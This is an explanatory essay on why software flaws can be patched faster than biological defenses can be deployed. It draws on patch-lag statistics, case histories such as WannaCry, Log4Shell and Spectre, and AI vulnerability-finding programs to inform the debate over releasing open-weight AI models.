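# Why Biological Defense Is Slower than Software Repair, and What That Means for Open AI Models

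## What does it mean to say that software can be patched and people cannot?

When someone finds a weakness in a program that an attacker could exploit, the program's maker can write corrected code and send it over the internet to the machines that run it. Human bodies also have weaknesses that germs can exploit, but nobody can fix them by sending out an update. Against a new disease, people depend on vaccines and drugs that someone has to develop, test, manufacture and deliver, or on measures such as filtered air that keep the germ away from them.

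This difference has become part of a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some developers publish their AI models for anyone to download, and the most advanced models are getting better at both hacking and biology. An Economist editorial, *From cyber-security to biosecurity* (2026), argued for treating the two skills differently: "Software can be fixed quickly, but human biology is far less malleable." The editorial concluded that governments must limit access to AI systems that might enable bioterrorism, especially models that nobody can recall once they have spread. The quoted sentence makes several claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others.

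### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness that can lead to harm when someone exploits it or an event triggers it. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen definitions. Most concern weaknesses in computer systems, such as errors in code or gaps in security procedures. One definition, "the inability to withstand adversity", would apply equally to a population with no immunity to a new virus.

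A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw an attacker could use. A flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a patch is called a zero-day. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), a NIST handbook for organizations, lists other ways to respond to a flaw, including putting a firewall in front of the faulty program, switching off the faulty feature, uninstalling the program or accepting the risk. But according to the handbook, only installing a patch or a newer version removes the flaw completely and leaves the program's functions intact.

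The nearest medical counterpart to a software patch is a countermeasure, which is a vaccine, drug or antibody that prevents or treats a particular disease. A measles vaccine, for example, does nothing against influenza. Masks and air filters work against many airborne diseases at once, so the term does not include them.

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a developer sets through training and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, modify them and run them on their own machines, which is also how The Indian Express described such models in its July 2026 report on the dispute. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users send requests and get answers back, and the developer can watch for misuse, refuse some requests or switch the model off.

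A bio-capable model is an AI model that can give substantial help with biological work that someone could misuse to cause mass harm. It is hard to say how much help counts as substantial. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity think tank SecureBio, argues that dangerous biological ability will probably emerge along a spectrum of uplift rather than as a single clear line that a model crosses. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a model compared with the other tools available, such as a search engine or textbooks.

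### Four steps of a defense

Any defense against a newly found weakness has four steps: someone learns of the weakness, someone makes a remedy, the remedy is distributed, and it takes effect. Souppaya and Scarfone divide the software process further, with separate stages for planning, testing and monitoring, but the four steps are enough to compare a computer with a body.

On February 11, 2026, the researcher Shaheen Fazim reported a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, according to Help Net Security's *Google patches Chrome vulnerability with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-2441)* (2026). The flaw was in the code that styles web pages. Chrome kept using a stretch of memory after releasing it, which allowed a malicious page to run an attacker's code inside the browser's sandbox, a sealed compartment that keeps web code away from the rest of the computer. Google released a fix two days later and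 acknowledged that an exploit already existed "in the wild", which made the flaw a zero-day.

Finding out about the flaw and fixing it had taken a few days. Distributing the fix takes somewhat longer, even though Chrome can update itself. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), a June notice about a different batch of flaws, said the new version would roll out "over the coming days/weeks". It also said Google might restrict access to bug details until a majority of users had the fix, which is sensible because a public description of a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders. A Google help page explains that updates normally happen when a person closes and reopens the browser, so someone who leaves it open for weeks may have a pending update that does not protect them until they relaunch it.

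Now suppose that a new respiratory virus starts to spread. No one reports it at first, because the early patients seem to have influenza or ordinary pneumonia. The virus passes from person to person, and defenders do not know what they are facing until a doctor notices something odd about a group of cases and a laboratory finds genetic material that matches no known germ.

Designing a remedy can be fast. The summary of The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast episode with the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, describes vaccine design as "amazingly" quick, at least for viruses that resemble ones scientists have already seen. Researchers must then test the candidate in living people to find out whether it works and is safe. Programmers test patches too, but they can tolerate more mistakes because a patch, unlike a vaccine, can be removed. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that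 an organization that installs a bad patch can uninstall it, go back to the previous version or restore the machine from a backup.

Vaccines are also harder to distribute than software patches. Once Google has written a patch, each additional copy costs almost nothing. A factory has to make every dose of a vaccine, and a nurse has to inject it into someone who is willing to have it. Even then, the immune system needs days or weeks to build its response, and some vaccines need a second dose before they protect well.

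### Response time and standing defenses

"Biological defense takes years" can mean two things, which the debate often confuses. One is response time, from the detection of an outbreak to the protection of most people at risk. The other is the years a country needs to build standing defenses, which are in place before an outbreak starts, such as clean indoor air, stockpiled respirators and routine surveillance. Dario Amodei called biological defense a "multi-year operational task" in a statement that his company, Anthropic, published in July 2026. The phrase could cover both meanings, although his example, the American COVID-19 vaccine program Operation Warp Speed, was a response to an outbreak already under way.

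The distinction matters because people fall ill throughout the response time, whereas engineers can refit a school's ventilation in an ordinary year, when no new disease is spreading. The cleaner air then starts protecting pupils on the first day of an outbreak, before any laboratory has identified the virus. It does not make a vaccine arrive sooner, but it lowers the number of people who catch the virus while they wait for one. A faster vaccine factory shortens the response time but does nothing for those infected in the first weeks.

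A stockpile of vaccine against a known virus is a countermeasure, and it is also a standing defense if it is in the warehouse before the outbreak. How much such preparation would help against an AI-assisted attack depends on how unfamiliar the virus is. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, published in War on the Rocks in October 2026 and written by a researcher in AI-accelerated bioengineering, argues that present AI tools can help people alter existing viruses but cannot invent new ones from scratch. On that view, defense depends mainly on being able to counter pandemics of known viruses.

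Software has standing defenses as well. Chrome's sandbox limited what an attacker could do with the flaw before Fazim reported it. Firewalls also limit attackers, as does dividing a network into parts so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the rest. These defenses take time to build too, and Souppaya and Scarfone concede that some of the changes an organization needs might take years to put in place. A fair comparison is therefore between a patch and a countermeasure, or between a sandbox and a ventilation system. Comparing a two-day patch with a ten-year building program exaggerates the gap between the two fields, because the patch is a response and the building program is a standing defense.

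### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument about open-weight models looks like this. The fifth premise is also the conclusion.

1. Developers and users repair software quickly.
2. Biological defenses arrive slowly.
3. Harm grows during the delay.
4. Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.
5. So openness is harder to justify for biological capability than for cyber capability.

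Writers often assert premises 1 and 2 together. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, for example, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) contrasted software flaws, which programmers can often patch within weeks, with HIV, which still had no vaccine. HIV is an extreme case, however, so it doesn't show how long a typical countermeasure takes. Writing a patch quickly also doesn't guarantee that everyone installs it quickly. The delay between a patch's release and its installation on the systems that need it is the patch lag, which may be much longer for a hospital with thousands of machines than for a person with a laptop.

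Premise 3 is most likely to hold for diseases that spread from person to person. Each infected person can infect others, so infections tend to multiply early in an outbreak. The time they take to double then determines how much harm a week of delay does. For a poison, or a germ that does not spread between people, delay still matters to those already exposed, who need treatment, but it creates few new victims.

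Premise 4 applies to hacking skill as much as to biological skill, so it cannot by itself distinguish the two, but it rules out the quickest remedy. If a closed model turns out to help attackers, its developer can withdraw it while defenders catch up. Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw it, and protection depends on how fast defenses can be put in place.

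A recent case suggests how much quick repair can matter when a company decides who gets access to a model. In 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, from general release and gave selected companies and government agencies early access. According to SecureBio, this gave defenders time to find and secure exposed systems before broader deployment. Early access to a model with biological capabilities would also teach defenders something about the threat, and they could start work on a vaccine or order more respirators. But they would have nothing like a software patch to send to the whole population the following week.

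If software repair turns out to be slow in many places, the contrast between the two fields would shrink. That would weaken the case for releasing models that are good at hacking, but it would not change the biological risk. Faster vaccines, however, would reduce the biological risk itself. Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only a comparison, and it leaves open whether the benefits of releasing a given model outweigh the risks.

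The argument also leaves out the difficulty of the attack. SecureBio notes that a model can find a software flaw, write code to exploit it and act directly inside digital systems, whereas biological harm requires someone to acquire materials and do physical work in a laboratory. That requirement offers some protection and could partly make up for the slowness of vaccines. The think tank still finds little comfort in it, since it regards biological risks as self-replicating, favorable to the attacker, and harder to observe and measure than cyber risks.

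### Where the comparison is loose

A patch removes a flaw from software, but a vaccine doesn't close the routes by which germs enter the body, such as the lungs. It exposes the immune system to a harmless version or fragment of a germ so that the body learns to recognize the real one. It protects only some of those who receive it. One vaccinated person may never catch the disease, while another catches it mildly and someone with a weak immune system gets little benefit.

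People cannot be patched as software can, partly because they vary more than computers do. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in cybersecurity*, observe that almost all computers use one of a few operating systems and chip designs, so one patch can serve an enormous number of machines. People carry different versions of the genes that determine which fragments of a germ their immune systems recognize. This variation makes vaccine development harder, but it also offers protection, since a germ that escapes notice in one body may not escape it in the next, whereas a flaw in a common operating system is present in every copy of the affected version.

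The phrase "people cannot be patched" also understates the body's ability to defend itself. A computer with a known flaw generally keeps it until someone intervenes, whereas an infected person's immune system starts working on its own defense, and many people recover from many diseases without any countermeasure. But network defenders have drastic options that doctors lack. Schrom and colleagues mention disconnecting an infected machine from the others, or shutting down its processes, to save the rest. Health authorities can ask people to isolate, but they cannot sacrifice a patient to protect others.

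Finally, biological and digital threats spread at different speeds. Schrom and colleagues note that a biological virus needs at least several hours to travel halfway around the world, while malware can get there almost instantly. A patch that takes days may therefore be late, while a vaccine that takes months may still come in time for many people if the disease spreads slowly. An exploit for the Chrome flaw already existed when Google released the fix, so even a repair within days may have come too late for some users.

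## How quickly are software flaws fixed in practice?

Google fixed the Chrome flaw two days after Fazim reported it, but Chrome is close to the best case because Google writes the browser, receives the reports and runs the system that delivers updates. Much other software depends on volunteers to write a fix and on thousands of organizations to install it. Premise 1 contains two claims, that developers write patches quickly and that users install them quickly, and the evidence for the second is much weaker.

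### From report to patch

A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker privately before telling the public. By convention, the researcher publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the maker finishes one sooner, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May progress report on the program that gave selected organizations early access to Mythos. A published flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared international catalog.

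The 90-day deadline doesn't measure how long repairs take. Anthropic also reports that the serious flaws Mythos found took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers, the people who look after open-source programs, had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The average probably covers only finished patches, in which case it leaves out slower repairs that were still unfinished.

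Even a finished fix may not reach the version that people run. Developers often work on a main copy of the code and have to add each security fix to older releases separately. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) introduces a podcast on which Nisimi discusses "backport gaps", where the main copy contains a fix that a released version lacks. Bressers writes that such gaps used to be very hard to find but are now very easy to find.

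The private period can also end too early. In 2026, two groups using AI found a pair of critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in PHP, a language that reportedly runs on around 70% of websites. They alerted the PHP Foundation, but details leaked well before the patch was ready, according to Sundararajan's *Black October*. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, said that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions after it. The first patch left out older versions of PHP, and volunteers did much of the repair work.

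### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response company, measures "time to exploit", the average number of days between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw. A negative number means that the attack came before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an average of 63 days in 2018, and its *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and five days in 2023. The average had fallen to minus one day by 2024, and Kutscher (2026) estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that it was minus seven days in 2025.

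Mandiant's series covers only flaws that someone exploited, so its average doesn't show that attackers exploit a typical flaw a week before its patch. Attackers had used 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 sample as zero-days, so the average mostly reflects how common zero-days are among exploited flaws. A mean also gives a lot of weight to any flaw that attackers had been using for months before anyone noticed.

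The security company VulnCheck reports a very different figure in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). For the 495 newly exploited flaws it identified in the first half of 2026, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. VulnCheck counts from publication, whereas Mandiant counts from the patch, and a third of VulnCheck's flaws were in content management systems, the software used to run websites. Attackers had exploited 23% of the 495 flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29% the year before. Both companies find that exploitation is getting faster on average, but VulnCheck's data do not support the idea that attackers almost always act before defenders do.

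Most flaws have no known attacks. The number of newly exploited flaws in that half-year was 1.4% of the number published. An organization that patches slowly may therefore escape harm for a long time, but it can't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit.

When attackers get in before a flaw is patched, the patch keeps out new intruders but doesn't remove those already inside. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, malware that spies place on network equipment, where it routinely survives reboots and standard repairs. Intruders using it have stayed in networks for nearly 400 days.

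### How long installation takes

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of flaws for which it has evidence of exploitation. These are the flaws organizations have the most reason to patch promptly. According to VulnCheck, a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, now advises patching especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

Few organizations come near that. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents, found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the cataloged flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. The patching data cover more than 13,000 organizations, according to CyberScoop. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that exploited flaws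 had overtaken stolen credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws, supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports a median of only nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. Qualys counts each flaw on each system separately, while Verizon's 43 days refers to full resolution. This probably explains much of the difference, since a hospital with a thousand affected machines may fix half of them in nine days and still need months to fix the last one.

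Defenders closed more instances in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the total grew by 78%, from about 296 million to 527 million. Abbasi concludes that only automated repair can close the gap. That conclusion suits a company that sells automation, but the same records do show that the old methods are not keeping pace.

These medians don't describe everyone. An organization whose systems a security company scans has at least some idea of what it owns. A small clinic with no technical staff may do much worse, and a home laptop that updates itself may do much better. CISA's catalog is also incomplete. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on its own list against its decoy machines, and only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalog.

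### Repair as decay

A median says when half the work is done, but attackers care about the other half. Suppose that owners patch a constant fraction of the remaining vulnerable machines each day. The unpatched share then halves over a fixed period, the half-life h, and after t days it is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

If the number of vulnerable machines halves every 30 days, a quarter are still vulnerable after 60 days and 12.5% after 90. In a company with 8,000 machines, that leaves 1,000 vulnerable after 90 days. Getting down to 1% takes about 200 days.

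Even 1% of machines left unpatched can be too many, because an intruder may need only one way in. If each of 300 machines on a network independently has a 1% chance of being unpatched, the chance that at least one is unpatched is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

Real repair slows down more than the formula predicts. In the Qualys records for 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA had listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. A half-life of about 18.5 days would produce that figure, and it would leave almost nothing open after six months. But Abbasi reports a long tail of 9%, roughly 47 million instances, with no near-term path to closure. A better formula sets aside a share p that nobody patches:

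S(t) = p + (1 − p) × 2^(−t/h).

With p at 9%, a half-life of about 15.5 days for the rest gives the same 35% on day 28. The two formulas then diverge:

| Days after listing | Share open, no tail (h = 18.5 days) | Share open, 9% tail (h = 15.5 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 35% | 35% |
| 90 | 3% | 11% |
| 180 | 0.1% | 9% |

These fits are rough because they treat every instance as unpatched on the day of listing, although owners had already patched about 12% of them. Still, they show that faster routine patching isn't enough, since halving the half-life would help a great deal in the first month but make almost no difference on day 180. Shrinking the tail of unpatched machines requires finding the forgotten ones and replacing those that can never be patched.

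Attackers have reason to keep looking for unpatched machines. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck found newly exploited in early 2026, about 30% had been public for more than a year.

### WannaCry and Log4Shell

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the Windows file-sharing system. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool that exploited the flaw. The WannaCry ransomware appeared on May 12, 59 days after the patch. It locked victims' files and demanded payment, and it spread by itself from one vulnerable computer to the next. If the number of unpatched machines halved every 30 days, about a quarter of machines would still have been vulnerable on May 12.

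WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, and hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available but had not been installed. The Slammer worm of 2003 had also spread through a flaw with an available patch, released six months earlier. WannaCry's first wave was stopped by a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, rather than by patching. He noticed that the malware tried to contact an unregistered web address before it ran, and when he registered the address, new infections largely shut themselves down.

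Log4Shell was harder to repair because many organizations did not know their software contained it. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep records of their activity. An employee of the Chinese company Alibaba reported it to Log4j's volunteer maintainers in late November 2021, and they had a fix about two weeks later. The fix was incomplete, so the maintainers released three more versions before the end of the year to address the remaining problem and related flaws.

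Log4j was built into thousands of other products, often as a component of a component. Companies had to find out which of their products contained it, and when they could not install the new version themselves, they had to wait for each supplier to send an update. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the flaw, concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. The number of vulnerable machines can also rise again, because restoring an old backup or installing an old product may bring the flaw back.

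### When one company controls the update

Browsers and cloud services avoid much of this delay. A Chrome user only has to restart the browser to apply a fix. The provider of a cloud service, such as web-based email, repairs the program on its own servers, and every customer gets the repaired version at the next visit. Customers face almost no patch lag, although the provider still has to write and test the fix.

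Companies also write fixes faster when they own the code. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also reports that customers of Claude Security, its tool for scanning and repairing code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes that speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

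Cloud providers can change their own code whenever they like, but they don't control the choices their customers make. Verizon found that organizations took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords or excessive access in their cloud accounts.

### What AI has changed

For most of computing history, finding serious flaws took rare skill, which limited both attackers and defenders. AI models have begun to remove that limit. In the first month of Project Glasswing, about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software, and Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them. Some open-source maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

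Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and estimate the severity of the suspected flaws it found. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, checked 1,752 of those the model had rated serious and judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be serious. By November the public ledger listed 37,966 findings from the company's models and only 217 fixes, 15 of them made since early September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which Patrick Garrity calls this a "staggering failure". In June the security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that the company would not release details.

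The ratio of 217 fixes to 37,966 findings exaggerates the failure, however, because the total includes findings that nobody has yet confirmed or reported to maintainers. The ledger also probably misses some repairs, since Garrity counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes it lists. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The May figure of 75 patches for 530 reported flaws is a fairer measure. That is only 14%, though many of the reports were just weeks old at the time.

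More reports do not automatically make software more secure. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had to read and reject 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

AI can also write patches. The US defense research agency DARPA ended its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. In the final, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. Two months later, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with human researchers reviewing each one. Anthropic also requires human approval, TNW (2026) reports, and in August it offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to pay for patching and automating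 it. So models are making fixes faster to draft, but a person still has to check each fix and users still have to install it.

Attackers can compare the old code with the patched code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated or look for a nearby mistake that the developer missed. According to ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* (2026), the security company Terra found that the share of open-source fixes reported as broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3% in 2026. Terra does not blame AI directly, and some of the increase may come from more people checking. But if AI helps attackers derive exploits faster, patch lag becomes more dangerous. With a half-life of 18.5 days, 96% of machines are still vulnerable after one day.

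So far there is little sign of a surge in successful attacks. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI, and said that discovering it may have prevented a wide-scale attack. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google researchers Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), counts 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. VulnCheck examined 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI help and could confirm that attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3%), about the same rate as for all flaws.

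On this evidence, AI has helped defenders more than attackers in finding flaws, as VulnCheck also tentatively concludes. Attackers have the advantage once a flaw is public, because so many organizations take weeks or months to install the patch. That advantage was already growing in 2025, before Mythos existed. Verizon's figures stop late that year, and nobody has yet published comparable figures on how quickly organizations installed the much larger number of patches released in 2026.

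## Which computer systems cannot be patched?

Some machines stay unpatched because their owners are careless, but others have owners who cannot install a fix. A cheap camera may have no practical way to receive new code, and a router's maker may have stopped writing patches for it. A power plant may be unable to pause for an update, or the flaw may be in a part of a chip that nobody can rewrite. The remedy is often new equipment, which can take years to reach everyone who needs it.

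### Devices that cannot receive an update

In 2016, malware called Mirai took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying factory-set passwords. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices. That October, attackers used part of this network to flood Dyn, a company that directed internet users to websites, with traffic. Twitter, Netflix and many other sites became hard to reach for hours.

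Restarting a camera removed Mirai, but the malware could return within minutes unless someone had changed the password. On some devices the owner couldn't change it, because the Chinese manufacturer Xiongmai had written it into the firmware, the device's built-in software. Xiongmai said it had corrected the problem in September 2015, but older devices kept the old firmware unless their owners found and installed the new version by hand. Owners had little reason to, since their cameras still worked and the attack harmed other people.

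Xiongmai recalled some cameras in the United States, and most of the others probably stayed in use until they broke. Suppose each camera lasts eight years and people have been buying them at a steady rate. If a safe model then replaces them in shops, a fraction 1 − t/8 of the vulnerable cameras will still be in use after t years, so half remain after four years.

From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require makers of most connected products to supply security updates, generally for at least five years, but cameras that are already installed will not benefit.

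### Products whose makers have stopped writing patches

Even a device that can receive updates eventually stops getting them. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet produced with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, covers equipment at the boundary of a network, such as routers, firewalls and the gateways employees use to connect from home. Such a device becomes unsupported when its manufacturer no longer looks for defects in it or issues patches. Hackers working for governments use unsupported devices to reach the newer systems behind them.

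When CISA released the fact sheet in February 2026, it also ordered federal civilian agencies to remove their unsupported edge devices. According to Cybersecurity Dive, agencies have 12 months to remove those on a CISA list, 18 months to remove the rest and two years to set up a process for replacing devices before their support ends. A CISA official said the year gives agencies time to invest in new technology, according to CyberScoop's *CISA tells agencies to stop using unsupported edge devices*. CISA can't force agencies to comply. It also doesn't plan to publish the list, so the companies and local governments that it hopes will do the same must check their own equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026) reports that in October the government's security chiefs were still working out how quickly agencies could deal with the devices using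 existing resources.

Agencies can move much faster if they are willing to disconnect a system. In September 2025, attackers were exploiting two flaws in Cisco firewalls, and CISA ordered agencies to disconnect unsupported models by the end of the month and to upgrade the others. At the end of that month, Shadowserver, a nonprofit that scans the internet, was still finding nearly 50,000 vulnerable Cisco firewalls worldwide, including both supported and unsupported models.

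A product that is still supported may contain a component from a supplier that no longer exists. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, had a simple fix that web server operators could install quickly. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that owners of industrial control systems and other equipment with a built-in web page had to wait for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its firmware. That took weeks, and it never happened where the manufacturer had gone out of business.

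CISA's three-day deadline for fixing the most dangerous flaws is little help for systems that cannot be patched. It applies when a flaw is under attack, the affected machine is exposed to the internet, and an attacker can automate the exploit and gain total control. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the deadline assumes a patch or other mitigation exists. The PHP flaws of October 2026 showed what happens when there is no patch. Agencies had three days to install the new versions, but CISA advised anyone still using PHP 8.1 or earlier to take those systems offline until they could update them, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026). Updating can break programs that depend on the old version.

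### Machines that cannot stop

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, can go unpatched for years or even decades because the system has to run without interruption, the software's developer has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. The paper contrasts this with Chrome, whose frequent updates leave little delay in patching. It gives no figures for how common long delays are, but other sources provide some evidence.

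In July 2019 the security company Armis disclosed eleven flaws, nicknamed URGENT/11, in VxWorks, an operating system for industrial controllers, medical monitors and other specialized machines. Armis estimated that the flaws affected 200 million devices. The maker of VxWorks had patches ready, yet 17 months later Armis reported that 97% of the affected industrial devices remained unpatched. Armis sells protection for such devices and sees mainly its customers' networks, so the figure may not be typical. If it is, and repair continued at that rate, patching half the devices would take about 32 years, and most would wear out before anyone patched them.

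An oil refinery may run for four years between full maintenance shutdowns. If its engineers install patches only during these shutdowns, a patch released at a random moment waits two years on average.

Medical devices are also hard to patch because a bad update can injure someone. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new firmware for Abbott pacemakers that an attacker within radio range could have reprogrammed. About 465,000 people in the United States had one. Each had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. Based on earlier updates, Abbott estimated a 0.003% risk that a pacemaker would lose all function, or about 14 people if everyone had the update. The FDA didn't recommend surgery to replace the devices, and a pacemaker can last a decade or more. The patch resembled a vaccine in that clinics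 had to deliver it to one person at a time and weigh a small risk of harm against a danger that might never arise.

The FDA generally does not require its approval for changes that only improve security, though manufacturers sometimes blame it for slow patching. A law in force since 2023 requires companies seeking to sell a new connected device to submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws, and to provide patches for critical flaws as soon as possible. But hospitals still use many machines they bought before the law took effect.

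### Flaws in the chip

When someone switches on an iPhone, it first runs a small program stored in read-only memory. Apple writes this program into the chip at the factory so that attackers cannot alter it, which means Apple cannot alter it later either. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in that program. The flaw affected every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X, which amounted to hundreds of millions of phones.

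Apple's 2018 chips didn't have the flaw, so the full remedy was a newer phone. But Apple kept selling the iPhone 8, which did have it, until April 2020, and some buyers will have kept their phones for years. A flaw that nobody can patch isn't necessarily serious, though. The danger from this one was fairly small, because an attacker needed to have the phone in hand and connect it by cable, and restarting the phone undid the attack.

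Spectre, which researchers announced in January 2018, was a more general problem that affected nearly every modern processor from Intel, AMD and Arm. These processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces that another program may use to work out secrets such as passwords.

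Software makers responded by restricting the guessing where it seemed most dangerous, which made computers slower. Microsoft estimated slowdowns of a few percent on recent Windows 10 machines and said most users of older machines running Windows 7 or 8 would notice the slowdown. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that one of the main software defenses failed on several generations of AMD and Intel chips. The extra protection needed to fix this slowed processors by 14% to 39% in their tests. Newer chips have some built-in protection, but data centers typically keep a server for several years, so replacing the older chips takes about that long.

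### Organizations that could patch but do not

Many other computers could be patched but are not. Murphy and Stone call the owners "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ too few security staff and install patches slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

Murphy and Stone think this neglect has often been a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers are scarce, an attack takes hours of their work, and the police sometimes catch them, so most weak companies are left alone. AI weakens all three limits because it can do much of the work, lets people with less training attempt attacks, and makes attacks harder to trace. If an attack takes only a few minutes of computing, hackers may target companies that were never worth a day of their time. AI also turns a published flaw into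 a working attack sooner, so even an organization that learns to patch as fast as today's best defenders may be too slow.

Murphy and Stone's main example is Equifax, a large credit-reporting company with its own security staff. In March 2017 it learned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a component of its web applications, and within days it had patched every copy it could find. But it missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application on May 13 and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice them and shut the application down. Years earlier, an audit had recommended automated patching and a complete inventory of equipment, but Equifax had not acted on it.

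AI could help these organizations too, for example by finding a forgotten server. Murphy and Stone agree, but they expect slow progress because each company has to fit the tools to its own systems. They also don't think faster patch writing would help much, since Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, says 96.9% of the flaws it reports are fixed by its deadline.

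A company could still decide that a breach would cost less than preventing one. Murphy and Stone reply that if it waits for a wave of attacks, it will have to compete for scarce specialists and may need years to modernize. Much of the damage also falls on customers and the public, who have no say in the company's security budget. Murphy and Stone therefore want governments to let consumers sue over breaches caused by poor security, and to subsidize audits for small firms.

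The argument explains well why slow patching persists. Its forecast of a dramatic increase in attacks in the near future is harder to support, since VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 show no such surge. WannaCry is also hard to reconcile with the idea that unattractive targets were safe. By Murphy and Stone's own figures, it caused more than $4 billion in losses and earned about $250,000 in ransom. Worms like WannaCry spread without anyone choosing their victims, so companies with little worth stealing were already at risk.

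### Isolation, filtering and replacement

An owner who cannot patch a machine can still make it harder to reach. A hospital can put an old scanner on a separate part of its network, where only the few computers that need its images can connect to it. Like quarantine, this reduces contact, so it works even if nobody knows what the threat is. A scanner can also stay isolated for its whole working life, while people can bear quarantine only for a while. But isolation and quarantine can both fail if some contact continues. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010, reached computers with no internet connection, probably on USB drives.

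Filtering leaves the machine connected but blocks some of the traffic. In its advice on PHP, CISA said that a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a website, might provide some protection until the owner could install the patch. Such firewalls mostly look for known attack patterns, so an attacker can evade them by rewriting the attack. Ventilation removes airborne particles whatever germ they carry, so it is more like a firewall that blocks every connection except those on a short approved list.

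Filtering has another weakness, because firewalls are among the edge devices that CISA wants agencies to replace. If a hospital protects its old scanner with an unsupported firewall, neither machine can be patched.

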